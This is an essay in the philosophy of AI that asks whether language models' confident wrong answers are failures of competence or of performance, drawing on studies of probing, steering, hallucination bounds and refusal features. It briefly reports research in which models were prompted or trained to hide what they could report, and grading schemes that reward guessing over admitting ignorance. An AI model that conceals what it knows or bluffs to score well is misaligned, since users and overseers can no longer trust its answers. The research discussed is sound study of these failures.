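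It can be hard to say which function training has produced. Millikan and Neander disagree over a similar question about frogs. Millikan thinks the signal in the frog's brain means food, because snapping helped frogs only when they caught food. The signal is then false when the frog snaps at a pellet. Neander thinks it means something small, dark and moving, because that is what the visual mechanism responds to, so for her the signal is true. Similarly, human raters may have rewarded answers that were both correct and convincing. The model's function could then be either to give correct answers or to convince raters, and the training history may not settle which. Automatic checks help, because a convincing proof with the wrong final answer gets no reward.

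Even an automatic check usually rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. Training with such a check could give a model the function of producing true answers, but Miracchi would say this is not yet a capacity for knowledge. A partial reply is that lucky guesses seldom succeed on new questions, so training over many questions tends to favour methods that work for a reason.

A thing can have a function that it is unable to perform, so a function is not a capacity. Training can make correct answers the standard for a model, but we still have to find out whether the model can meet that standard.

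### Competence and performance in machines

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, her knowledge of a language, from her performance, which can suffer when she is tired or distracted. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that we should use the same distinction when we compare people with machines. A machine may make a strange mistake because it lacks a capacity, or only because something prevented it from showing a capacity it has.

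Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without mentioning knowledge, to avoid assuming that machines know things. A system's performance is how closely its behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and its competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard in ideal conditions. They complain that researchers often use the distinction to discount a model's successes but rarely to excuse its failures.

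A competent model can fail a test because the test requires something besides the competence it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether models are sensitive to grammar. In one, they asked the model which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". In the other, they checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Models often did better on the second test. Answering a question about grammar requires more than sensitivity to grammar, and many fluent speakers also find such questions hard at school.

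Unequal tests can also make a comparison with people unfair. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

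A model may also have too little computation available. Geiping and colleagues built one that can repeat its internal processing any number of times before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it filled the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. With the same parameters and the same question, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

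In other cases, the interference comes from within the model. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 10 + 5 = 3. The network formed a general method of adding, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers. This is close to a defective exercise in Fix's sense, and the imperfection is internal, since the network had a method for the sums but had not yet fully developed it.

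*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect scores from machines while overlooking people's mistakes. It accepts that we might excuse some errors by both. But if human competence is closer to human performance than linguists have assumed, we should count people's errors too.

### When a model counts as trying

Another proposal adapts an old analysis of human ability, according to which a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. Since a language model may not literally try to do anything, the proposal counts an output as an attempt at a task if it is best explained as directed at that task. A model then has a capability if its attempts reliably succeed in some set of conditions.

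Suppose a user tells a model to print 57 whatever she asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model prints 57, which is the right answer, but it would also have printed 57 for 24 + 34. If she instead tells it to print a random number between 50 and 60, it may print 57 by luck, and a different number when she writes "plus" instead of "+". The model was not adding in either case. If it had been, its output would have changed with the numbers and stayed the same when only the wording changed.

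The new proposal helps with a difficulty for the defective-exercise account. Kern could say that the pupil who wrote 44 for 36 + 18 was adding because she took herself to be adding, but a model may not take itself to be doing anything. We can look at the model's other outputs instead. If it prints 44 for 36 + 18 but 42 for 27 + 15, adding explains its outputs better than ignoring the carry does, because ignoring the carry would have given 32 for the second sum. The 44 can then be a failed attempt at adding, even if the model has no conception of what it is doing.

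The proposal has limits. No test of outputs can distinguish two capacities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. Understanding a text and merely tracking which words occur together might be such a pair. Testers following the proposal also disregard outputs that were not attempts, so they have to decide in advance what counts as an attempt. Otherwise, they could defend any claim that a model has a capability by discarding the failures.

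### When a failure counts against a capacity

Someone could also defend the claim that a model has a capability by excusing every false answer as a failure of performance, and saying that the model would have given the right date in ideal conditions. Almost any model would count as competent by this standard if ideal conditions can include a question that states the right date. Kern's appeal to favourable circumstances ran the same risk.

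Grzankowski and colleagues hold that a failure isn't evidence against a capacity if an equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the capacity. Their example is models that miscount the letter r in "strawberry". They compare this mistake to a limit on perception, because a model receives the word as a few larger pieces, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters. This excuse is a good one because we can test it by putting spaces between the letters, so that the model receives them separately. If the model still miscounts, the excuse fails.

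If we excuse a model's error, we should therefore name what interfered, and the model should do better when we remove it. Millière and Rathkopf add that the interfering demand must be independent of the capacity we are testing. We also have to check that removing the interference didn't supply the missing capacity. Lampinen's examples, for instance, might have taught the models how to do the task instead of clarifying what the task was. We could check this by giving the same examples to a model trained on text with scrambled word order. If it did as well as the others, the examples would explain their success.

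People sometimes make mistakes that seem to show a lack of understanding. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", though the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on her son, whose father has just died. Language models have answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother even when the riddle is changed so that his mother is the parent who died. In both cases, people or models may have given the usual answer because the question looked familiar. This may excuse the model's mistake, but we won't know until we test whether it answers correctly when the same problem appears in an unfamiliar form.

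People sometimes agree about the interference but disagree about whether it is independent of the capacity. Webb and colleagues gave models puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", and the models did as well as the average person or better. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which models do badly without a tool that runs computer code. Millière and Rathkopf think counting is a separate demand that hinders people less than it hinders models. But someone could reasonably say that finding the letter two places further on is part of solving this analogy.

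If a model succeeds only with such a tool, it is also unclear whether the capacity belongs to the model or to the system that includes the tool. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agentic language model as a model together with a "harness", the code that calls the model and its tools. The capacity to count positions may then belong to the whole system, while the model has only a capacity to write a program that counts.

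One false answer can't settle whether a model has a capacity that it exercised badly. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the wording may have been ambiguous, the output may vary by chance, or the marking program may have misread the answer. For the Declaration, a tester could ask separately when Congress adopted the text and when most delegates signed it, and repeat both questions in different words. If the model usually gives 2 August for the signing, "4 July" was probably a slip. If it always gives 4 July, we need other evidence before we treat the error as a slip.

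Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to find out whether something interfered is to look inside the model. But they warn that the information researchers find in a network can contribute little to what the network does. The true date might be detectable somewhere in the model without being available for answering the question, just as the true size of a disc might be available to a person's hand but not for saying how big the disc is.

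## Confident wrong answers from a system that holds the right one

A language model may answer that most delegates signed the Declaration of Independence on 4 July 1776, but give the right date, 2 August, when the question is reworded. The wrong answer is then hard to explain by a gap in what the model learnt. Researchers have found many errors like this, as well as right answers in the internal states of models that print wrong ones. In each case we need to ask what shows that the model holds the answer, and whether the model could have used it. These errors differ from deliberately false answers, such as those Dingeto (2026) obtained in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* by prompting or training models to hide what they could otherwise report.

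### Answers lost to a change of wording

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first tested which general-knowledge questions each of three models could answer. The models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the questions came from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times, five of them with some randomness, and was counted as knowing the answer only if all six were right. Each model met this standard on about two thirds of the TriviaQA questions and a third of the Natural Questions.

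They then asked the same questions with different introductions. Even ordinary, sensible requests produced errors. Llama had answered that the national animal of Greenland is the polar bear, but when asked to be truthful and accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". Other introductions imitated a hesitant user or contained a story, full of typing errors, about a weak student who only needed to pass a test. Depending on the model and the introduction, between 3 and 14% of the answers that had been right six times out of six became wrong.

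To find out how many of the errors were confident, they used three measures of certainty. One was the probability of the first token of the answer (a token is a word or part of a word), and another was the gap between that probability and the runner-up's. The last measure, semantic entropy, is low when a model's repeated answers all mean much the same. For each measure they chose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9 and 43% of the errors were above it. They combine certainty and knowledge into four classes of error:

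| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Certainty misalignment is fairly rare. With ordinary requests, a model went wrong on at most about 11% of the questions it could answer, and at most 43% of those errors were confident, so it made confident errors on fewer than 5 in 100 of these questions. But confident errors tend to recur on the same questions when the prompts change. On Natural Questions, using the probability measure, a model's confident errors under different sets of prompts overlapped by 26 to 41%, compared with only 5 to 14% for random samples of its errors of the same size. Training a model to follow instructions can also make its errors more confident. The base Mistral model gave about a fifth of its errors a probability of 0.5 or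 more, while the instruction-trained version gave about a fifth of its errors a probability of 0.9 or more.

The test for knowledge is the weak point, because the prompts that established what a model could answer contained three worked examples and the later prompts contained only one. The missing examples may explain some of the errors. Simhi and colleagues checked how they had sorted the questions by steering, which means adding to a model's internal states the average difference between its states for right answers and its states for wrong ones. Steering supplies no outside facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the right answer. On TriviaQA it corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on questions the model had passed, and 5 to 7% on questions it had failed. This difference supports the sorting, but steering left uncorrected about four fifths of the errors the model supposedly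 made despite knowing the answer.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar pattern in much larger models. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions without the passage. Two questions were direct, like "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and two were reversed, like "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33% of them when they had to answer immediately, without the reasoning stage that the researchers call thinking.

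Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A model has encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it knows the fact only if it passes all four questions, so an encoded fact counts as a recall failure if the model misses even one question. But models could also recognise answers that they could not produce. They did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could pick it from a list.

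### Two known facts and a wrong choice

A model can also go wrong when combining two facts, even if it can state each one separately. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes someone who could be either scientist, then adds a detail that rules one out. In one illustration, the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the detail is that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model that picks Einstein has followed a familiar association despite the "not". For each pair, Hu and colleagues also asked two separate questions about the decisive detail, one for each scientist.

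Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its thinking set low, answered both separate questions correctly for 76.34% of the pairs. It still chose the wrong scientist in 18.99% of those, and these cases made up 60.66% of all its errors. We can work out its overall error rate from these figures:

0.7634 × 0.1899 ≈ 0.145

0.145 / 0.6066 ≈ 0.239

So it chose wrongly despite having both facts on about 14.5% of all questions. Its overall error rate was about 23.9%, which agrees with the 699 errors Hu and colleagues counted. Having the facts did help, since the error rate rose to 39.74% when at least one of the separate answers was wrong.

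Hu and colleagues tested eight settings of models from four families. Depending on the setting, 36 to 80% of errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. The shares were highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made few errors and had helped write the questions. All these shares may be somewhat too high, since a model can get a separate question right by luck. The errors are confident only in that the models did not hedge, because they had to choose one of two names.

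When the researchers put profiles of both scientists into the prompt, Claude's errors fell from 699 to 5. Claude could evidently compare the candidates once it was given the facts, which suggests that its errors usually came from failing to retrieve the right facts for the question.

Hu and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between associations. In simplified form, their theory says that

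P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≈ (F_wrong / F_right) × (S_wrong / S_right)

where F is how common an association was in the training text and S is how strongly it leads to its answer. If the misleading association was four times as common and both lead equally strongly to their answers, the wrong answer is four times as probable. To derive this, they assume that once the prompt has named the two candidates, nothing else in it changes their relative weight. That assumption does most of the work, because the decisive detail is in the prompt and ought to change the balance. They present it as a description of one kind of case, and they could not measure the frequencies in the training text of the models they tested.

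The simplest version of the idea, that models pick the more famous name, failed when tested. Claude chose the wrong scientist 17% of the time when that scientist was the more famous one, and 34% of the time when he or she was not.

Another 500 questions concern everyday choices and state the decisive fact outright. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over. A model chose walking. Gemini answered 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

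### Answers that can be read inside a model

Asking a model more questions may never reveal an answer that it holds but does not print. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore trained a probe, a small program that makes predictions from a model's internal states. The probe predicted whether a proposed answer was right from the state the model reached after processing the question and answer together.

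They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question they drew 1,000 answers from the model, and added the right one if it had not come up. They then formed every pair of a right answer and a wrong one, and measured knowledge as

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

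One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Pairing each of the two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, for a K of 0.375, while the probe ranked it higher in all eight, for a K of 1.

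Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best score based on the models' output probabilities, with a difference of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure is 7.2% if we count only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

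This probe had a proposed answer to assess, so it shows at most that reading the right answer has a distinctive effect on a model. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the right answer before the model had read or printed any answer. They gave 500 questions to each of eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A model processes a question in a series of layers, and they examined its states in the middle layers at the end of the question. They counted the right answer as readable if its first token scored higher there than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other cities when the question asks for a birthplace.

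A trained probe could read the right answer in 27 to 31% of the failures, where the model then favoured a different token. Two other methods gave 23 to 42% and 33 to 43%. All three agreed on only 10 to 16% of the failures, so whether an answer counts as readable depends a good deal on the method. Neither Ruscio and Thompson nor Gekhman and colleagues selected errors for confidence, but Gemma's answer about the bus shows that such errors can be confident.

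### Whether the model can use what a probe finds

As Millière and Rathkopf warned, what a probe finds in a model may contribute little to the model's answers. A more basic worry is that the probe learnt the answers during its own training and found nothing in the model.

The experiments address the basic worry fairly well. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on different facts and asked it to rank answers to the same question, so it could not succeed just by learning which questions are easy. Ruscio and Thompson trained a second probe in the same way as their first, but with a random candidate labelled as the right answer. This second probe picked the right answer in 10 to 15% of failures, close to the 11% expected from choosing at random among nine candidates. The properly trained probe did better by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model, so the models' states do contain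 some information about the right answer, but in fewer failures than the headline figure of 27 to 31% suggests.

It is harder to show that the model can use this trace. For each model they tested, Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 questions that it answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. They copied the internal state from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers, and let the model finish. It then chose the right first token in 56 to 89% of cases. When they copied the state from a successful answer to a different question, it did so in at most 12%. The copied state therefore carries something specific to the fact, and the model can use it. But that state came from a successful run, so this doesn't show that the failing run contained the same thing.

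In another experiment on the failing runs, Ruscio and Thompson removed the component that pointed towards the right answer at the layer where it was most readable. The right answer's raw score in the model then fell a further 1.4 to 3.5 points behind its rival's. Removing a random component of the same size changed the gap by less than 0.1. So the readable component seems to contribute something to the right answer's score even when that answer loses. They treat this result as provisional because some of their records may have been matched to the wrong questions.

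Other results suggest that a readable answer is not one the model was about to give. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the right answer's support in the model's final state to a level typical of its successes, the model chose the right first token in 83 to 92% of all failures, but the full answer was right in only 31 to 38%. Among failures in which the right answer was about equally far behind, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, though they should have been the easiest to correct if the model had nearly given the right answer. The adjustment is also directed at the right answer, so it is more like telling someone the first syllable than helping her remember.

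In another paper titled *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the first token of the right answer and let them continue, much like telling a person the first syllable. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token, while a random first token made accuracy worse. But the right beginning might only help a model guess, just as someone who hears "pol" might guess "polar bear" without remembering anything about Greenland. The study therefore also compared right beginnings with wrong ones of the same type that the model had found equally probable. The models continued the right beginnings more confidently. Since a wrong beginning also narrows down the possibilities, this is better evidence that the models held the answer.

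The same experiments suggest that models make many of these errors with low confidence. In every model, uncertainty about the first token helped predict whether the answer would be wrong. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found are therefore probably a minority of the errors models make despite holding the answer.

Sometimes we don't need a probe. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), when a model had to judge validity with YES or NO, the gap between its scores for the two words ranked valid cases above invalid ones with a score of 0.887, where 1 would be perfect. The information was lost only when the model turned those scores into an answer. A model that leans towards YES can give YES a larger lead in valid cases than in invalid ones and still print YES for both, just as scales that read five kilos too heavy still rank people correctly by weight.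 In cases like this the information reaches the model's output scores, so it makes little sense to call it hidden.

The most convincing evidence that a model can use the knowledge it holds is that it sometimes does. Simhi and colleagues' models had each given the right answer six times. Sok and colleagues report that, of the errors corrected by the first token, the models could correct most by their own reasoning without it. Even these results don't show whether a model stored the fact or inferred it from other facts. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that researchers who use output tests or probes don't usually check their conclusions against the model's training data.

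### The tests of grounds and recovery

The question about the tractor most clearly passes the test of grounds, because it specifies what the mechanic has to watch. A readable trace is not enough by itself, because the model may be unable to use it.

Thinking provides a better test because it adds no outside facts. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts models had encoded but could not recall immediately. These models resemble Longworth's wine drinker, who corrects herself by attending to the taste she remembers. With more thinking, Claude's error rate on pairs of scientists where it had both facts fell from 19% to under 3%. Gemini's rate was already about 2% and did not improve. Thinking might sometimes help a model infer an answer it never stored, but Calderon and colleagues counted only facts the model could supply without thinking when shown the original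 passage.

However, a model that answers immediately may have everything it needs to work out the answer without yet having the answer, just as a bookkeeper can have all the figures in front of her before she has added them up. Whether the model had grounds depends on whether grounds can include what a system would have found with more time. Longworth's case of the drinker doesn't settle this, because she had already tasted the wine.

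The errors in Simhi and colleagues' experiment pass the test of recovery automatically, because the researchers chose questions that the models could answer under another prompt. To explain these errors by interference, we would still have to say what interfered, and a request to be accurate is hardly an abnormal condition for answering a question. Ruscio and Thompson found some evidence that common words crowd out rarer ones. In 67 to 82% of failures, the model's average final state already favoured the wrong token, and this bias correlated with token frequency. But removing the component associated with frequency recovered the right token in only 2 to 5% of failures. Like the finding about famous scientists, this suggests that popularity is not enough to explain the errors.

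The facts that models never produced in 1,000 attempts have not passed the test of recovery. Gekhman and colleagues found them only by proposing the answer to the model and examining its response.

### Which account fits

The tractor question is the best example of good grounds badly used. The decisive fact was in the prompt, but the model's answer didn't reflect it, just as the wine drinker had the taste and gave the wrong name. In the scientist questions, the model may never have retrieved the two facts when it had to choose between the names, in which case it had no grounds to misuse. It could state both facts in reply to other questions, but its errors almost disappeared when the facts were in the prompt.

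Llama's answer about Greenland seems best described as a defective exercise of a capacity to recall facts, provided that a model can have such a capacity. Llama had answered correctly six times, and most of its right answers stayed right with the new introductions. Its mistake is also related to the right answer, since it named another Arctic animal. This is weak evidence, though, because a model that had only learnt which animals live in the Arctic might have said the same. Ruscio and Thompson's results are stronger evidence, because their models' states sometimes favoured the right answer over others of the same type, as we might expect if the models had begun to recall that particular fact and then gone wrong.

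A language model's answer takes shape over many layers, so recall, like adding, has steps that researchers can examine. If wording that should make no difference disrupts those steps, the imperfection is internal in Fix's terms. Training has then given the model a way of recalling the fact, but one that doesn't work reliably across different phrasings of the question.

Millar would say that Llama did not exercise its ability to recall the national animal of Greenland when it answered "Arctic fox". He can accept every measurement above, because on his view the readable traces show only that training contributed to the wrong answer, as it did to the birdwatcher's. He could also say that Llama has a narrower ability, to recall the animal when a prompt contains three worked examples. The defender of defective exercise then has to explain why we should attribute the broader ability instead. The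 usual reason is that the broader ability explains more of the model's successes, and Millar can accept this without accepting that the model exercised that ability when it failed.

Millar can more easily account for the facts that the models never produced in 1,000 attempts. A person who can always pick a former neighbour's name from a list, but never produces it unaided, can recognise the name but cannot recall it. If the models are like her, they have no ability to recall those facts and so cannot have exercised one badly. McDowell or Kern could reply that the models exercised a general capacity to recall facts, which failed in these instances. Both descriptions fit the data, because we can't tell from counting answers whether to credit a model with one capacity for many facts or a separate capacity for each.

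We could learn more by measuring how far a failing run follows the same course as a successful one. If the two matched until the last few layers, it would be natural to say that the model was recalling the fact until something interfered. If they differed from the beginning, it would be more natural to say that the model never started to recall it. Ruscio and Thompson's copying experiments give a hint. When they replaced the outputs of a group of early layers with those from a successful run, the model chose the right first token in 21 to 45% of cases. When they did the same for a group of middle layers, it did so in 39 to 74%. So in many cases, something that could have corrected the answer was already missing well before the last step, although the experiments do not show where the difference began.

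## Confident wrong answers from a system that lacks the right one

A language model can also give a wrong answer because it never learnt the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. The answers were confident only in the sense that the model did not hedge. Three different dates in three attempts suggest that none had a high probability. Kalai and colleagues think that the first stage of training makes such guesses likely, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward them.

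### From sorting answers to producing them

Developers first train a base model to predict a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues argue that this model will produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the text is true. They compare producing answers with the easier task of sorting answers into valid and invalid ones.

For questions about birthdays, an answer counts as valid if it gives the right date or admits ignorance. Half the examples used to test a sorter are valid answers drawn from the text. The other half pair a person with one of the 364 wrong dates, chosen at random. Any base model can serve as a sorter if we accept answers to which it gives a probability above 1/364 and reject the rest.

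If the sorter accepts a wrong date for someone, the model must give that date a probability above 1/364. Half the test examples are wrong dates, so this date makes up 1/728 of the examples about that person. The model therefore produces it more than twice as often as it occurs in the test.

Or suppose the sorter rejects valid answers that make up 10% of the text, because the model gives each of them too little probability. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its own answers will also fall below the threshold. Each person has only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and below the threshold these have a combined probability of less than 2/364, so nearly all of that 10% must be wrong dates. The rejected answers make up 5% of the test examples, so the model's error rate is again about twice the sorter's.

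Kalai and colleagues combine the two cases in a lower bound. For birthdays it is

model's error rate ≥ 2 × sorter's error rate − 2/364 − δ

where δ measures miscalibration, as the difference between the share of the model's answers that lie above the threshold and the share of the text's answers that do. If the sorter is wrong about 10% of the examples and δ is 0.01, at least 18% of the model's answers are false.

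Training tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave too much probability to the answers above the threshold as a group, scaling down all their probabilities would reduce its average penalty. A model that always printed "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated if the text mostly gives dates. The bound therefore doesn't imply that every model must produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers would produce none if it printed "I don't know" whenever it had no entry for a question.

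The bound is higher when the sorting is harder. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to reject misspellings it has never seen, but no pattern connects people's names with their birthdays. Sorting can also be hard because the model is too simple. Some older language models chose each word based only on the previous two. Such a model cannot complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", because both beginnings end in the same two words. It will get at least half of these completions wrong, however much text it learns from.

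### Facts that appear once in the text

Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training text. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has recorded only once. By Turing's method, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species that is not yet on her list. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further questions will concern people whose birthdays are missing. The base model can only guess these birthdays, and a guess is wrong 364 times in 365.

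So the birthdays that appear once need not be the ones that the model gets wrong, since it might memorise them all. They matter because they indicate how many others are missing. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them that appear once. If s is 0.2 and the model is perfectly calibrated, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, but a hundred million guarantee about 18%.

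This explains why error-free text would not solve the problem. False sentences cause additional errors, as when a model repeats a popular misconception, but removing them would not supply a birthday that is missing from the text. Adding admissions of ignorance would not solve the problem either, and the theorem allows for them. Writers say "I don't know" about facts that they lack, and a model can't learn from this which facts it will lack.

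The theorem fits some well-known errors poorly. In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) discuss models that invent books and articles. Authors publicise their work, so most titles should appear many times in the training data, and the theorem would then predict few errors. Kalai and colleagues answer that the theorem gives only a lower bound, so models can make more errors than it predicts, and suggest that the models represent titles badly. Their answer is consistent, but it means that facts seen only once explain little about one of the most familiar kinds of invented answer.

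### Why guessing pays

When developers train a model further, they compare versions by their scores on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests. Nine give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth may score "I don't know" lower than an answer that contains some false statements.

Under right-or-wrong grading, a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, and "I don't know" scores nothing. Over a thousand such questions, a model that guesses will on average give about three right dates and 997 wrong ones, and so score about three points more than a model that always answers "I don't know."

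Kalai and colleagues propose that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the examiner wants a model to have before it answers. If t is 0.75, the cost is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only if p is above 0.75. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. A random guess at a birthday loses almost 3.

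Two of OpenAI's models show how much grading matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it declined to guess, not because it had learnt fewer facts. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

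Human ratings encourage guessing, as test grading does. OpenAI accepts, in a post also called *Why language models hallucinate*, that tests do not directly cause false answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people whose ratings developers use in training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Developers who changed the tests but kept the ratings would still reward some guesses.

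Another objection, in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), is that learning when to abstain does not correct a false picture of the world. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the false claim that most delegates signed the Declaration on 4 July. Even if a wrong answer loses 3 points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, given the model's probabilities. Kalai and colleagues would class this as an error learnt from the training text, and they do not claim that penalties remove every error.

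Definitions of hallucination also differ. The later papers extend a 2024 theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. According to *Innovation* (2026), under that theory a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. By that definition, a true conclusion that a model worked out for itself would be a hallucination. The later papers count only falsehoods as errors, which is better for identifying when a capacity for knowledge has failed.

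*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic theory by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can match every computable function on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues' database is compatible with this proof because it avoids falsehoods by leaving questions unanswered. Hallucination is unavoidable if every failure to give the right answer counts as one, but that definition seems too broad, since it would include a person saying that she doesn't know someone's birthday.

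### Recognising a name without having the facts

Rewarding a model for declining to answer helps only if the model has some mechanism for detecting which answers it lacks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made of "features", units that often correspond to a concept a person can name. They traced how these features affect one another, then checked their findings by strengthening or weakening the features in the original model.

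Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". But when Lindsey and colleagues asked it the same question in a conversation, it apologised and declined to name a sport. In conversations, features that lead to refusals are active by default, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. Other features respond to people and topics that the model has facts about and suppress the refusal. This happened when the question was about Michael Jordan, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

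When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin, it gave a false answer, naming an apparently random sport such as chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical", as though it no longer had an answer.

A similar error occurred without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, who is less well known. Some of the known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues reduced their activity enough, Haiku declined the Karpathy question too. It seems that recognising Karpathy's name suppressed the refusal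 even though Haiku had no paper of his to name.

This explanation is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by large amounts relative to their normal activity, and strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. They estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. But an earlier paper by Ferrando and colleagues, *Do I Know This Entity?*, independently supports the general idea. They found internal patterns that mark whether a model recognises a name, and changing these patterns could make a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

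We also need to know that Haiku lacked the answer. If it could have named one of Karpathy's papers had the question been worded differently, its mistake would be an error made despite having the knowledge.

### A misleading sign or a bad judgement

A man who recognises a woman across a room may walk over, confident that he knows her name, and find that he doesn't. He was right that he had met her before, but recognising her misled him into thinking he remembered her name. Someone who explains error by misleading appearances can describe Haiku's error in the same way. Its features responded correctly to a familiar name, and a familiar name is usually a good sign that a model has facts about the person. The "appearance" here is an internal state that normally accompanies having an answer and leads the model to give one. Nothing need appear to Haiku in the way a scarf appears to a shopper.

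Someone who explains error as a defective exercise of a capacity will say that the man had to judge whether he knew her name, and judged badly. Haiku's features play the same role, because they affect whether it answers or refuses. If their function is to detect when Haiku can answer, they failed, even if they correctly detected a familiar name.

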